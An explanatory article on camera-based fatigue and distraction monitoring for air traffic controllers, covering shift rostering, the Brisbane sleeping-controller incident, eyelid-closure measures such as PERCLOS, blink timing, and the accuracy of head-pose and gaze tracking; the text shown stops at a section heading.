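# Camera monitoring of fatigue, drowsiness and distraction in air traffic controllers and other control-room operators

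## Fatigue in the control room and how it is managed without cameras

Camera-based fatigue monitoring uses computer vision to judge from video of a person's face whether they are drowsy, tired or looking away from the task. The software measures how far the eyelids have closed and where the head and eyes point, then turns these measurements into a score or an alarm. Carmakers already install such systems to monitor drivers, and researchers are now trying them on console operators, especially air traffic controllers. Whether a control room needs them depends on how fatigue affects controllers and how well existing methods manage it.

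Controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and tell pilots when to climb, turn, land and take off. Some work in airport towers, others in radar rooms that handle arrivals or high-level traffic. In *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025), a co-author who used to work in the tower of a country's busiest airport describes orderly stretches alternating with peaks that build quickly, rather than the constant tension of the popular picture. Even at a peak, the controller has to keep some capacity in reserve for an emergency.

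Air traffic runs around the clock, so controllers work rotating shifts. The fullest European account is the *Study on the Analysis, Prevention and Management of Air Traffic Controller Fatigue* (2024), which the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the consultancy Welbees carried out for EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. In the 24 rosters they analysed, the average shift lasted 8 hours 14 minutes. The longest that providers let a controller work without a break averages 90 minutes in radar centres and 154 minutes in towers, though individual limits vary widely. In the United States, short staffing adds overtime. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), from the National Academies, reports that 31 percent of US facilities were more than 10 percent below their staffing standard in fiscal year 2024. Many facilities have also used the "2-2-1" schedule, in which a controller works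 two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and a midnight shift within one week. The start times move earlier as the week goes on, which leaves less and less time for sleep.

### Asleep at the console in Brisbane

At about 5:15 on the morning of 9 December 2022, a controller arriving for work at the Brisbane air traffic centre found the night controller asleep across two chairs, under a blanket and still wearing a headset. The night controller had sole charge of the airspace around Cairns, which had no aircraft in it at the time.

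The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the night in *Air traffic controller incapacitation, Brisbane, Queensland, on 9 December 2022* (2024). The console log shows five gaps in activity after 2 am, the longest almost 63 minutes and the last about 15. The investigators could not establish when the controller fell asleep, but they found that sleep was likely. It was the middle of the night, there was almost no traffic, and the controller had slept too little over the previous two days and was working a seventh night shift in nine days. Lying down under a blanket made sleep more likely still.

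Nobody was harmed, but if a pilot had called, the controller might have woken with sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, and the first instruction might have been late or wrong. The controller had not filed a fatigue report, and later told investigators that they had felt "moderately tired", 5 on a seven-point scale, which was fairly normal for a night shift.

Such cases are rare, but Brisbane is not the only one. In March 2011, two airliners landed at Washington's Reagan National Airport without hearing from the tower. FlightGlobal reported that US investigators attributed the controller's loss of consciousness to lack of sleep, successive midnight shifts and scheduling practices. In September 2025, CTV News reported, a flight from Paris circled off Corsica for 18 minutes because the controller at Ajaccio had fallen asleep.

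### Why one alarm cannot cover everything

EU law defines fatigue as a "physiological state of reduced mental or physical performance capability" that results from sleep loss, long wakefulness, the phase of the body clock, or workload. It builds over hours and days. Drowsiness, used here to mean the same as sleepiness, is the state between waking and sleep, and it can come and go within seconds. A microsleep is a brief, unintended episode of sleep during activity, lasting 1 to 30 seconds according to EASA's contractors. People often do not know they have had one.

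The other three conditions have less to do with sleep. Mental fatigue comes from sustained mental work or monitoring, and it can grow without the operator noticing. The vigilance decrement is a decline in how well a person detects rare signals as they keep watching for them. Distraction is a shift of attention away from the task. It is called visual distraction when the operator also looks away, and cognitive distraction when only their thoughts are elsewhere.

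Drooping eyelids reveal drowsiness and many microsleeps, but a controller whose vigilance has declined, or who is thinking about a quarrel at home, may still be looking at the radar screen with open eyes. A three-second microsleep fills 5 percent of a one-minute window, so it barely changes a score averaged over the minute, while an alarm fast enough to catch three seconds of closed eyes cannot detect a week of bad sleep. The remedies also differ. A buzzer can wake a person or bring their eyes back to the screen, but someone on a seventh night shift needs to be relieved and then to sleep.

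### What to check a detector against

Anyone who builds or tests a fatigue detector needs an independent measure of fatigue, called a reference measure, to compare it with. Four kinds are common, and each has a weakness that carries over into any detector validated against it.

The simplest method is to ask operators a single question about how tired they are. The Samn-Perelli scale runs from 1 (fully alert) to 7 (exhausted), and the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (extremely sleepy). People become worse at judging their own impairment as sleep debt accumulates, so their ratings are less reliable when they are most needed.

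The psychomotor vigilance test measures performance. Signals appear at unpredictable intervals over several minutes, and the person being tested presses a button in response to each one. The test records reaction times and lapses, which are very slow responses. It does not depend on anyone's opinion, but controllers cannot take it while controlling aircraft.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As a person nears sleep, the waves of relaxed wakefulness, at 8 to 13 cycles per second, give way to slower ones at 4 to 7. EEG comes closest to observing sleep directly, but specialists still disagree on what counts as a microsleep, and EEG does not measure how well a controller handles traffic.

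Finally, trained observers can grade a person's drowsiness from video of their face. This is convenient for camera research, but the observers judge by the same eyelids and head movements as the software, so the two can agree and both miss a tired person who looks awake.

These measures are not simply interchangeable. In a smaller exercise with 20 controllers, EASA's contractors found no significant correlation between self-rated fatigue and reaction-time results.

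*Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* tested 17 licensed controllers on a three-minute signal-detection task before a shift, during a break and after the shift. The controllers also rated their sleepiness each time. Over the shift they slowed down and had more lapses of attention, particularly at night, but they still missed few signals outright. The researchers think the controllers traded speed for accuracy, which would mean that fatigue can slow a controller down well before it causes an error anyone would log.

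The researchers also compared the 17 controllers with 36 healthy young adults who had been awake for 20 hours. By this comparison, the controllers already had some impairment before the shift began, and the researchers suspect accumulated sleep loss. This evidence is weaker because the two groups were different people in different settings and the sample of controllers was small.

### How providers manage fatigue now

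Control rooms manage fatigue first through the roster. EU rules require each provider to set eight elements of it, including the longest duty, the longest time at the position without a break, the number of consecutive working days and the rest after night work. Providers choose the values themselves, within national law and labour agreements. Breaks and naps supplement the roster. An expert panel consulted by EASA's contractors rated beds and quiet rooms near the operations room among the most useful measures outside the roster.

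Controllers file fatigue reports when they feel unfit or when tiredness played a part in an incident. All the European providers surveyed have some channel for this, but the resulting numbers are hard to believe. The European incident database held only 184 fatigue-related entries for the ten years from 2013 to 2022. Of these, 59 had an actual or potential unsafe outcome, and all 59 came from eight of 32 countries. One provider told the contractors that its own count of fatigue reports and related incidents had risen from 64 in 2021 to 419 in 2022, which is more in one year than the whole database shows for the decade. The contractors found no fatigue-related accident or serious incident in the region over that period. This is somewhat reassuring, but records like these cannot establish how often fatigue degrades a controller's work.

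Some providers also use biomathematical models, which estimate how much sleep the working hours allow, account for the body clock and produce a fatigue score for each shift. The score describes a typical person on that roster, so it cannot show whether a particular controller slept badly. Airservices Australia, which runs the Brisbane centre, used such a model, but none of the 16 European providers whose staff the contractors interviewed did.

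Brisbane therefore had nearly all the defences, and ATSB's investigators traced how they failed. The published roster complied with the planning rules and scheduled at most two night shifts in a row. But the Cairns unit had 19 controllers where it needed 23, and managers filled the gaps by changing shifts at short notice. Rostering software checked those changes against principles looser than the planning rules. It gave no warning about the 9 December shift, even though the controller had 64 hours off after four night shifts instead of the recommended 83.

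When the investigators later ran the actual hours through two models, the results conflicted. FAID gave the shift a peak score of 78, just under the limit of 80.4 that Airservices applied to its published rosters. FAST predicted 70 percent of normal effectiveness, equivalent to being awake for 21 hours.

Human judgement did not make up for the software. On other nights, when the system did flag this controller's shifts as high risk, supervisors entered the light traffic as a low risk, although their guidance classed very low traffic as a high risk because boredom brings out sleepiness. The supervisors described the assessment to investigators as a "tick box" exercise. The controller worked three more nights after being found asleep.

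### What the EASA survey found

The European survey provides the best available estimate of how common serious fatigue is among controllers. For ten consecutive days, 216 volunteers at six providers logged their sleep and work in an app and rated their fatigue on the Samn-Perelli scale after each session at the console. The average rating was 2.78, which is low. A rating reached the critical level in 63 duties, or 5.6 percent. Earlier studies of aircrew that used the same method found 12 to 15 percent.

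EASA's contractors define "critical" inconsistently, as a score of 6 or 7, as anything above 5, and as anything above 6. The first two are equivalent on a scale of whole numbers, but the third would include only the top score. They use "higher than 5" for the count of 63 duties, so they most likely mean 6 or 7. The Brisbane controller's score of 5 would not have been critical under any of these definitions.

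The contractors then calculated how the risk of a critical rating changed with features of the roster. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Roster feature | Change in risk of critical fatigue | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Night duty | +253% | below 0.001 |
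| Evening duty | −24% | below 0.001 |
| Each extra hour of duty | +10% | below 0.001 |
| Each extra rest day after a night duty | −43% | 0.06 |
| Each extra consecutive working day | +27% | 0.08 |
| Each extra hour in one work session | +33% | 0.09 |

An increase of 253 percent makes the risk about three and a half times as large. If the baseline is the overall average of 5.6 percent, roughly one night duty in five involves critical fatigue. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the contractors give that average as the baseline in one passage and an ordinary day duty in another. The night effect looks reliable and fits what is known about body clocks.

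The effects in the last three rows all miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the contractors list them among their main findings and in places call the effect of consecutive days significant. The effects may well be real, since 63 critical duties is a small sample, but they are too uncertain to use for setting a duty limit. The contractors also tested each factor separately, so the percentages overlap and cannot be added together. For example, monotonous traffic raised the risk by 120 percent, but traffic is often monotonous at night, so some of that increase may come from working at night.

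Two biomathematical models, applied to rosters from 16 providers, had classed about 15 percent of shifts as high risk. The contractors take the lower figure from the self-ratings as a sign that providers manage fatigue fairly well. They could be right, but the models could also overpredict, or tired people could underrate their tiredness, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. About 7 percent of the controllers at the six providers took part, all volunteers.

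### Counting hits and false alarms

The 5.6 percent matters for any detector, because rare conditions are hard to detect without many false alarms. Take 1,000 duties, 56 of them with critical fatigue, and an invented system that sorts them like this:

| | Fatigued | Not fatigued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 94 | 139 |
| No alarm | 11 | 850 | 861 |
| Total | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |

The system detects 45 of 56 fatigued cases, a sensitivity of 80 percent, and correctly raises no alarm in 850 of 944 non-fatigued cases, a specificity of 90 percent. The other 94 non-fatigued cases trigger false alarms, so only 45 of the 139 alarms are correct, a precision of 32 percent.

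The F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and sensitivity divided by their sum, is 46 percent here. Accuracy, the share of all cases sorted correctly, is 89.5 percent, which is lower than the 94.4 percent a system would get by never raising an alarm.

Precision depends on how common fatigue is among the cases tested. If half of the 1,000 cases were fatigued, as they may be in a laboratory data set, the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a precision of about 89 percent.

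Some studies instead report a correlation, a number from −1 to +1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. Even a strong correlation between a camera score and self-ratings does not establish where to set the alarm or how often the alarm would be wrong.

### Why cameras attract interest

None of the present methods objectively measures a controller's fatigue while they are handling traffic. A roster model estimates fatigue from planned or recorded hours, and a reaction test takes the controller away from the traffic. A self-report depends on the controller noticing the fatigue and being willing to report it. Even motivated people tire of filling in forms. Grzeszczuk and colleagues recall a two-week experiment in a simulated lunar base where researchers taking part struggled to complete short reports on their own condition.

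A camera measures continuously and requires no action from the controller. It could in principle detect a change at four in the morning, between radio calls, when no supervisor is nearby. For this reason, EASA's contractors, who tried eye tracking on a small scale, recommended further work on webcam-based eye tracking, alongside wireless EEG and speech analysis, with "due consideration of ethical and data privacy issues". Controllers have reason to care about these issues because a camera that monitors drowsiness all night also records how a named employee behaves at work. Grzeszczuk and colleagues expect operators to fear that employers will use constant monitoring to evaluate them and weed some of them out.

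## How a camera measures eyelid closure and blinking

An eyelid monitor works from video of a face. In each frame, software finds the face, locates the eyes, measures the gap between the lids and classifies the eyes as open or closed. At 30 frames per second, it makes 1,800 such classifications a minute, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the final score.

### Lighting and filming the face

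Radar rooms are often dim, and a lamp bright enough for an ordinary camera would bother the controllers. Purpose-built systems therefore usually light the face with near-infrared, which people can barely see. Wolter, Berrio Perez and Shan note in *Blinking Beyond EAR* (2025) that the pupil and iris also contrast strongly under this light.

HIPNOSIS, an EU-funded project led by the Swiss research centre CSEM, built a system of this kind for airline pilots and installed it in a cockpit simulator. *Hardware Implementation of Pilot-Non-intrusive cOgnitive States Identification System*, the project's report in the EU research database CORDIS, describes four near-infrared cameras and four custom-made illuminators. Having several cameras makes it easier to keep the eyes in view when a pilot turns. According to CSEM's *HIPNOSIS*, the illuminators flash 60 times a second at a wavelength of 850 nanometres,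 in step with the cameras. Flashes as short as a millisecond allow a short exposure, which keeps a moving face sharp. The light falls in the lowest risk group of the European lamp-safety standard, which matters for anyone who would sit in front of it all night.

The software processes 40 frames a second and delivers its result about 50 milliseconds after each image. It calculates head position, blink rate, blink duration and two measures of eyelid closure, including PERCLOS. CSEM says the system matches high-end commercial ones but gives no error rates to support this.

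Driving research often uses simpler camera setups. For *Driver Drowsiness Classification Based on Eye Blink and Head Movement Features* (2020), Dreißig, Baccour and colleagues recorded about 134 hours of simulated driving with a camera and infrared lighting on the steering column. The camera supplied a confidence value with its eyelid signal, which software can use to exclude doubtful frames. For *Eye Image-Based Algorithms to Estimate Percentage Closure of Eye and Saccadic Ratio* (2013), Gupta combined an ordinary greyscale camera with a near-infrared one to cover day and night.

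A control room should be easier to film in than a cockpit, where the light varies from very bright to dark (CORDIS, *Cockpit camera system monitors pilots' eye gaze and tracks hand gestures*). In *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, Abe (2023) notes that staff in air traffic control units sit in fixed positions, move their heads relatively little and don't need sunglasses. Abe still wants researchers to validate the measurements in real workplaces before anyone relies on them.

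### From a face to an eye opening

The software next detects the face. Viola-Jones, an older method that is still common, looks for characteristic patterns of light and dark patches, while newer detectors use neural networks trained on many example images. Both kinds can fail in bad light. Peng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Neural Network Model Based on Real Mountain Road Data*, modified a neural network to find drivers' eyes and mouths despite dusk and the shadows of branches, and recognised fatigue states with an average accuracy of 85 percent.

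Once the software has found the face, it marks landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and points along the lids. Soukupová (2016), in *Eye Blink Detection Using Facial Landmarks*, puts the average error of good landmark detectors at less than 5 percent of the distance between the eyes. Even an error of this size can matter because the gap between the lids is also small. If an eye is 30 pixels wide and the eyes are about 60 pixels apart, 5 percent is 3 pixels, and a normal lid gap may be only 9 pixels. Higher resolution and smoothing over several frames reduce the problem.

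Soukupová and Čech (2016), in *Real-Time Eye Blink Detection using Facial Landmarks*, turned the landmarks into one number per frame, the eye aspect ratio (EAR):

EAR = (|p2 − p6| + |p3 − p5|) / (2 |p1 − p4|)

Points p1 and p4 are the corners of the eye. Points p2 and p3 lie on the upper lid, above p6 and p5 on the lower lid. The vertical bars mean the distance between two points. If both lid distances are 9 pixels and the eye is 30 pixels wide, the ratio is 18 divided by 60, or 0.30. If the lids come together until both distances are 3 pixels, the ratio drops to 0.10. When the operator leans towards the camera, the eye's height and width in the image grow by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

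The simplest way to classify a frame is to count the eye as closed when the ratio is below a fixed threshold. The right threshold depends partly on how much closure the system requires. The eye in this example has a ratio of 0.30 when open, so it is 67 percent closed at 0.10, and an 80 percent criterion would require a ratio of 0.06. Because people's eyes also differ in shape, some systems set a threshold for each person.

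Software cannot distinguish a blink from a squint or a smile using a single frame, so Soukupová tried two methods that use the sequence of frames. One learns from labelled examples how the eye's height-to-width ratio typically dips and recovers during a blink. The other estimates whether the eye is open or closed in each frame, then identifies blinks by how long the closure lasts. Gupta's software compared the whole image of the eye with learned patterns instead of using landmarks.

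### Head angle and the eyelid angle

The eye aspect ratio uses distances in a flat image, so it changes when the head tips or turns, even if the eyelids do not move. If the eye were flat and had a true ratio of 0.30, tipping the head 40 degrees towards or away from the camera would shrink the eye's visible height by about a quarter and lower the ratio to 0.23. Turning the head 40 degrees sideways would shrink the width instead and raise the ratio to 0.39. Real eyes are curved, so the actual figures will differ, but a nod can still be measured as a partial closure, and a real partial closure can be missed when the head is turned.

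Wolter and colleagues proposed the eyelid angle to reduce this effect. Their software estimates the landmarks in three dimensions, with seven on each lid, and fits a plane to each lid. The angle between the planes measures how far the eye is open. When the head turns sideways, the software gives more weight to the eye that is more visible to the camera.

In a test on an animated digital face with its lids fixed at 60 degrees, the measured angle was off by an average of 2.8 degrees when the virtual camera moved up and down and 3.3 degrees when it moved from side to side. The measured angle varied much less than the eye aspect ratio.

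The results were worse for eyes that were closed or nearly closed. Over a range of head positions, the average error was 18.3 degrees with the lids fully closed (0 degrees) and 14.6 degrees with the lids at 10 degrees. Wolter and colleagues count an eye as closed below 20 degrees, so errors of this size can give a closed eye a reading close to the threshold, or a nearly closed eye a reading above it. The errors grew mostly with vertical rotation. One cause is that a single camera does not measure depth, so the software has to infer it from a flat image. The eyelid angle is an improvement for open eyes, but accuracy matters most for drowsiness monitoring when the lids are almost shut.

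### How PERCLOS began

PERCLOS, the percentage of time for which the eyes are mostly closed, is the best-known measure built from these frames. It began as a way to test other detectors. *Research on Vehicle-Based Driver Status/Performance Monitoring* (Wierwille and Ellsworth, 1994) describes a Virginia Tech project to detect drowsy drivers from their steering and lane-keeping. The researchers needed independent definitions of drowsiness to check their algorithms against, and one they chose was the percentage of a minute in which the eyes were 80 to 100 percent closed. An experimenter watched the volunteer's face on a monitor and tracked the eyelids by hand with a sliding control. The team did not think anyone could measure this in an actual vehicle.

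They also cautioned that drivers may not show slow eyelid closure "until they are severely drowsy and/or impaired", a reservation that later enthusiasts for PERCLOS have tended to overlook. In one of their experiments, eight volunteers worked on arithmetic and letter-search tasks after midnight, and three showed no signs of drowsiness.

The measure became prominent through a sleep-loss experiment that the Federal Highway Administration's *PERCLOS* summarised in 1998. Fourteen men stayed awake for 42 hours and took a 20-minute psychomotor vigilance test every two hours. Researchers compared six detection technologies with the men's lapses on the test. Trained scorers rated eyelid closure from video, but glare made four men's recordings unusable. For the other ten, the correlation between PERCLOS and lapses over the whole period ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 and averaged 0.88. For one of the competing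 blink monitors, the correlation ranged from −0.48 to 0.90. PERCLOS also tracked lapses better than the men's own ratings of sleepiness did.

This evidence is strong, but it comes from extreme conditions. Over 42 hours without sleep, people go from fully rested to barely able to stay awake, so there is a wide range of drowsiness to measure. All the technologies predicted lapses less well from minute to minute than across whole 20-minute tests, and an alarm has to work from minute to minute.

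### Calculating PERCLOS

A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 1,800 frames in a minute. If the software classifies the eyes as closed in 216 of them, PERCLOS is 216 divided by 1,800, or 12 percent, and the eyes were closed for 7.2 seconds. That total could come from a single long closure, which would be alarming at a radar console, or from 36 blinks of a fifth of a second each, which might mean only dry eyes.

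PERCLOS was originally meant to capture slow droops of the eyelids and leave out ordinary blinks, but researchers have not agreed on how to do this. Abe found studies that ignored closures shorter than 250, 400 or 500 milliseconds, and others that counted every blink. Some studies count an eye as closed when it is less than 30 percent open, rather than less than 20 percent. "Fully open" can mean the person's widest opening, the diameter of the iris or the diameter of the pupil. A PERCLOS of 12 percent from one product may therefore not be equivalent to 12 percent from another. A threshold taken from a published study is safe to use only with the same definition and preferably the same device.

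### Timing a blink

Each blink takes longer as people become drowsy, so blink duration is a useful measure in itself. Soukupová gives a usual duration of 100 to 400 milliseconds, while the HIPNOSIS report gives an average of 100 to 150. An earlier system that Soukupová describes classed people as awake if their blinks lasted under 400 milliseconds, drowsy if they lasted 400 to 800 and sleepy if they lasted longer. Software can also time the closing, closed and reopening phases separately.

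Another measure is the amplitude-velocity ratio, the distance the lid travels divided by its highest speed. If the eyelid angle changes by 40 degrees during reopening, the ratio is 0.1 seconds at a peak speed of 400 degrees a second and 0.2 seconds at 200 degrees a second. Large blinks are normally faster than small ones, so the ratio helps to distinguish a sluggish blink from one that is slower only because it is small.

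Blink rate is a weaker guide to drowsiness in console work. Adults blink 15 to 20 times a minute on average, but only three or four times when they look steadily at something, as in reading. The software may therefore have only a few blinks a minute to average when a controller is concentrating on a screen. Stress can also raise the blink rate.

Blink measures need many more frames per second than PERCLOS. PERCLOS only estimates a proportion, so occasional samples can be enough, and *Design and Implementation of Real-time Algorithms for Eye Tracking and PERCLOS Measurement* (2015) sets the minimum at four frames a second. At that rate, a whole blink can fall between two frames. Wolter and colleagues tested blink detection on animated faces at three frame rates and scored it by dividing the number of correct detections by the sum of correct detections, missed blinks and false detections.

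| Frames per second | Time between frames | Frames in a 0.2-second blink | Blink detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 ms | 0 or 1 | not tested |
| 10 | 100 ms | 2 | 51% |
| 30 | 33 ms | 6 | 95% |
| 40 (HIPNOSIS) | 25 ms | 8 | not tested |
| 50 | 20 ms | 10 | 95% |

Thirty frames a second is enough to detect most blinks, at least in a clean animation. At the same rate, the detection score was 89.4 percent on 16 real videos of people acting out yawns and microsleeps. Measuring the phases of a blink requires a higher frame rate. When Wolter and colleagues went from 30 to 50 frames a second, the measured closing time fell by 32 percent, although the simulated blinks followed the same pattern. If a control room switched to faster cameras but kept its old thresholds, its staff could appear more alert even if their alertness hadn't changed.

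Their method also analyses blinks only once a minute, using the last 90 seconds of data, which is too slow for a microsleep alarm.

### Where PERCLOS works and where it does not

Abe's review covers nearly three decades of research, but as a narrative review it may have missed relevant studies. PERCLOS works best when people are very sleepy and doing a monotonous task. It usually rises during vigilance tests after a night without sleep and in simulated night driving, and several studies found that it also rises on real roads. It also tracks how often people miss sounds, so the lapses do not happen simply because people cannot see with their eyes closed. This matters for controllers, who have to hear pilots as well as watch a screen.

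The evidence is much weaker for moderate sleep loss, which is closer to what a rotating roster produces. Caponecchia and Williamson, whose work Abe includes, tested 41 adults in a driving simulator and found that PERCLOS did not change between normal sleep and a loss of two or four hours. Long closures also seem to be a late sign of drowsiness on the road. *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* found that closures of more than two seconds occurred mostly when sleepiness ratings on the Karolinska scale were already high.

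Some people also keep their eyes open when they are short of sleep. Cai and colleagues had drivers spend two hours on a closed track after 29 hours awake. PERCLOS rose in the 16 drivers aged 21 to 33 but not in the 17 aged 50 to 65, although the older drivers' lane-keeping still got worse. Abe, who counts older adults among the groups less vulnerable to drowsiness, suggests that they were inattentive rather than falling asleep.

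Aviation studies so far provide little support for PERCLOS. McKinley and colleagues kept ten adults awake for up to 28 hours and gave them simulated target-finding and drone tasks. The participants' performance worsened but PERCLOS did not change, and a measure of how irregularly the pupil moved tracked reaction times better. The equipment may partly explain this, since PERCLOS also did not rise during the vigilance test, where other researchers have repeatedly found an increase. In the review's one field study of controllers, PERCLOS rose on later shifts in only one of the two groups.

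The result can depend on the device. Jackson and colleagues used two systems to measure 22 young adults after a night without sleep. Copilot, a camera that sampled only about three times a second, showed no change in PERCLOS. Optalert, which measures the eyelids with reflected infrared light, showed an increase in the time the eyes were closed.

In driving simulators, other measures often did better than PERCLOS. Blink duration was the best indicator of crashes in one comparison and of the driver's fatigue level in another. In others, a steering-based algorithm or a combination of brain waves and eye movements did best. The amplitude-velocity ratio did best in a vigilance test with sounds. No measure was consistently best, so there is a good case for combining several and little basis for using PERCLOS alone to measure fatigue.

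Measuring blinks and eyelid closure before a shift may be more useful than these mixed results suggest. In a two-week study of night-shift workers, blink duration and PERCLOS measured before a drive best predicted eye closures longer than half a second during the drive. A short check at the start of duty would also spare controllers eight hours of filming, although it could not detect drowsiness that began later in the shift.

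### Glasses, glare and lowered eyes

Many errors occur because the camera can't see the eyes clearly, whether or not the person is sleepy. Glasses frames and tinted lenses can hide the eyelids, reflections can cover the pupil, and a turned head can take the eyes out of view. Abe suspects these losses help explain why PERCLOS performs worse in driving than in laboratory tests, where people look straight ahead.

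PERCLOS can depend as much on how the software treats missing frames as on how many are missing. Take the earlier minute with 216 closed frames, and suppose glare hides the eyes in another 300. If the software leaves those frames out, PERCLOS is 216 divided by 1,500, or 14.4 percent. If it counts them as open, the result is 12 percent. Some studies count an eye as closed whenever the software cannot find the pupil, which would raise the result to 28.7 percent. Under that rule, reflective glasses could make an alert controller look dangerously sleepy. A useful display would show how much of each minute the camera measured.

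Looking down is a particular problem for measuring eyelid closure in control rooms. When a person looks at a keyboard, a paper flight strip or a display set into the desk, the upper lid follows the eye down and covers part of it. In images from a camera mounted above the main screen, this can look like a slow closure, and reading may keep the lids lowered for several seconds. Wolter and colleagues did not test lowered gaze, but their largest errors came with nearly closed lids and vertical rotation, which occur together when a controller reads at desk level.

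A lower camera has a better view of downcast eyes, but hands and equipment may block it. Software can also look for the iris and pupil, as HIPNOSIS does, and treat the eye as open while enough of them is visible. It can also stop scoring whenever the head tips forward. This prevents some false alarms, but scoring would also stop when a controller fell asleep and their chin sank to their chest.

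## How a camera measures head position and gaze, and what that says about distraction

A camera that tracks only the eyelids often cannot tell a controller reading a flight strip from one nodding off. Tracking the direction of the head and eyes helps, and also provides the main evidence a camera can collect about distraction.

### Finding the direction of the head

Head pose consists of three angles: pitch for nodding, yaw for turning and roll for tilting. The classic way to calculate them combines the landmarks on the face image with a three-dimensional model of a typical head, on which the same points have known positions. The software searches for the rotation and position of the model that would make its points fall on the landmarks. For each point:

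s (u, v, 1) = K (R X + t)

X is the point's position on the model. R rotates the model, and t translates it to its place in front of the camera. K describes the camera, chiefly its focal length. (u, v) is where the point should appear in the image, and s is a scale factor that depends on the point's distance from the camera. There are six unknowns, three for the rotation and three for the translation, and each landmark gives two equations. With plenty of landmarks, the software finds the R and t that minimise the total squared distance between expected and detected points, then calculates pitch, yaw and roll from R.

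A camera can detect a head turn because the nose moves sideways relative to the eyes. If the tip of the nose sits 3 cm in front of the eyes, turning the head 20 degrees moves it about 1 cm relative to them. When the face is 70 cm from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the tip shifts about 15 pixels in the image, which is easy to detect.

A neural network can also estimate the angles directly. Zhang, Lu and Huang (2020), in *A Driver Fatigue Recognition Algorithm Based on Spatio-Temporal Feature Sequence*, trained one to find 68 landmarks and the head pose together. On 689 test images, its average error was 3.8 degrees in pitch, 2.4 in yaw and 1.4 in roll. Pitch matters most for detecting drowsiness and was the least accurate, but a 20-degree drop of the head is still detectable with an error of 4 degrees.

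### A nod and a look at the keyboard

Zhang and colleagues describe drowsy nodding as a repeated swing of the head, which makes the pitch angle fluctuate. Someone who looks down to type usually lowers the head once, keeps it there and raises it again. These invented readings, in degrees below the normal position, show the difference:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
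| Drowsy nod | 0 | 6 | 14 | 22 | 3 | 9 |
| Look at keyboard | 0 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 25 | 0 |

In practice, the same pattern of head pitch can have different causes. Pitch also fluctuates when a controller keeps glancing between keyboard and screen, and it stays steady when one has fallen asleep with chin on chest, much as it does during reading. Eyelid data and keystrokes would distinguish many of these cases.

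Zhang and colleagues combine head pitch with the state of each eye and mouth opening over five-second windows, because the signs of fatigue they filmed lasted three to five seconds. Their ten videos, filmed in a laboratory for driver monitoring, included talking and smiling as well as yawning, long eye closures and nodding. A control-room system would also need recordings of people typing and reading at desk level.

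Head pitch may also indicate mental fatigue. *Lightweight ML-Based Method for Mental Fatigue Assessment Using Human Facial Video*, by Hamoud, Othman and colleagues, cites an earlier study that found it among the strongest predictors, along with heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. But head pose is only a rough guide to what a person is looking at, because the eyes can move to the next screen while the head stays still.

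### Two ways to estimate gaze

Most precise trackers shine near-infrared light at the eye, which produces a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to this reflection, and software converts the offset between them into a point on the screen. A simple version uses one formula for the horizontal position and another of the same form for the vertical:

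x = a₀ + a₁p + a₂q + a₃pq + a₄p² + a₅q²

Here p and q are the horizontal and vertical offsets. The six coefficients differ between people, partly because the line of sight is a few degrees off the axis of the eyeball, by an amount that varies from person to person. The tracker therefore needs calibration. The person looks at several known points, often nine, and the software finds the coefficients that fit best. More advanced trackers use a three-dimensional model of the eye and allow more head movement.

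An ordinary webcam has no infrared lamp to produce a reliable reflection, so its software passes images of the eyes or face to a neural network trained on pictures of people looking at known points. The network estimates the direction of gaze, and the software combines this with the position of the head to find where the line of sight meets the screen. *Eye Gaze Controlled Interfaces for Head Mounted and Multi-Functional Displays* (2020) describes a webcam tracker built for cockpit displays.

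Webcams need no special hardware, but their images show the eye in very little detail. If an eye is 30 pixels wide in the image, turning it by 1 degree moves the iris by only about a fifth of a pixel. Glasses, poor light and faces unlike those in the training pictures add to the error.

### What a degree means on the screen

The gaze error on the screen is roughly the viewing distance multiplied by the tangent of the angular error. At a viewing distance of 70 cm, an error of 1 degree is about 1.2 cm on the screen, and an error of 4 degrees is about 4.9 cm.

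*Designs and Algorithms to Map Eye Tracking Data* (Kang, Mandal and colleagues, 2016) gives a typical error of 0.4 to 0.5 degrees for infrared trackers used with small displays. In the paper's experiment, run with the US Federal Aviation Administration, controllers sat 55 to 70 cm from a full-size radar display and the error was 0.5 to 1 degree. The researchers discarded the data from five of the ten controllers because of technical problems with the tracker and simulator. These figures are ten years old, and newer trackers may do better. Webcam errors vary so much with the camera, lighting and calibration that the 4 degrees in this table is only an illustration. The target sizes are also rough assumptions.

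| What is the controller looking at? | Target width | Infrared tracker, 0.5–1° | Webcam, 4° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which screen | 50 cm | Yes | Yes, except near the edges |
| Which part of the radar screen | 15 cm | Yes | Roughly |
| Which aircraft label | 2–3 cm | Usually, if labels are well apart | No |
| Which line of the label | 0.5 cm | No | No |

Labels on a radar display are often close together. Each aircraft appears as a symbol, a line showing its direction and speed, and a block of text that the controller can move. A sector may contain 50 or more aircraft, and their labels can overlap. Kang and colleagues drew a shape around each aircraft, updated it every second and added a margin for eye-tracker error. They recommended the margin that matched the most fixations to exactly one aircraft each.

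This makes the data easier to analyse, but it does not prove that the controller was looking at that aircraft. On their display, a 1-degree error at a viewing distance of 70 cm is about 50 pixels, enough to assign a glance to the neighbouring label.

### From gaze to a judgement about attention

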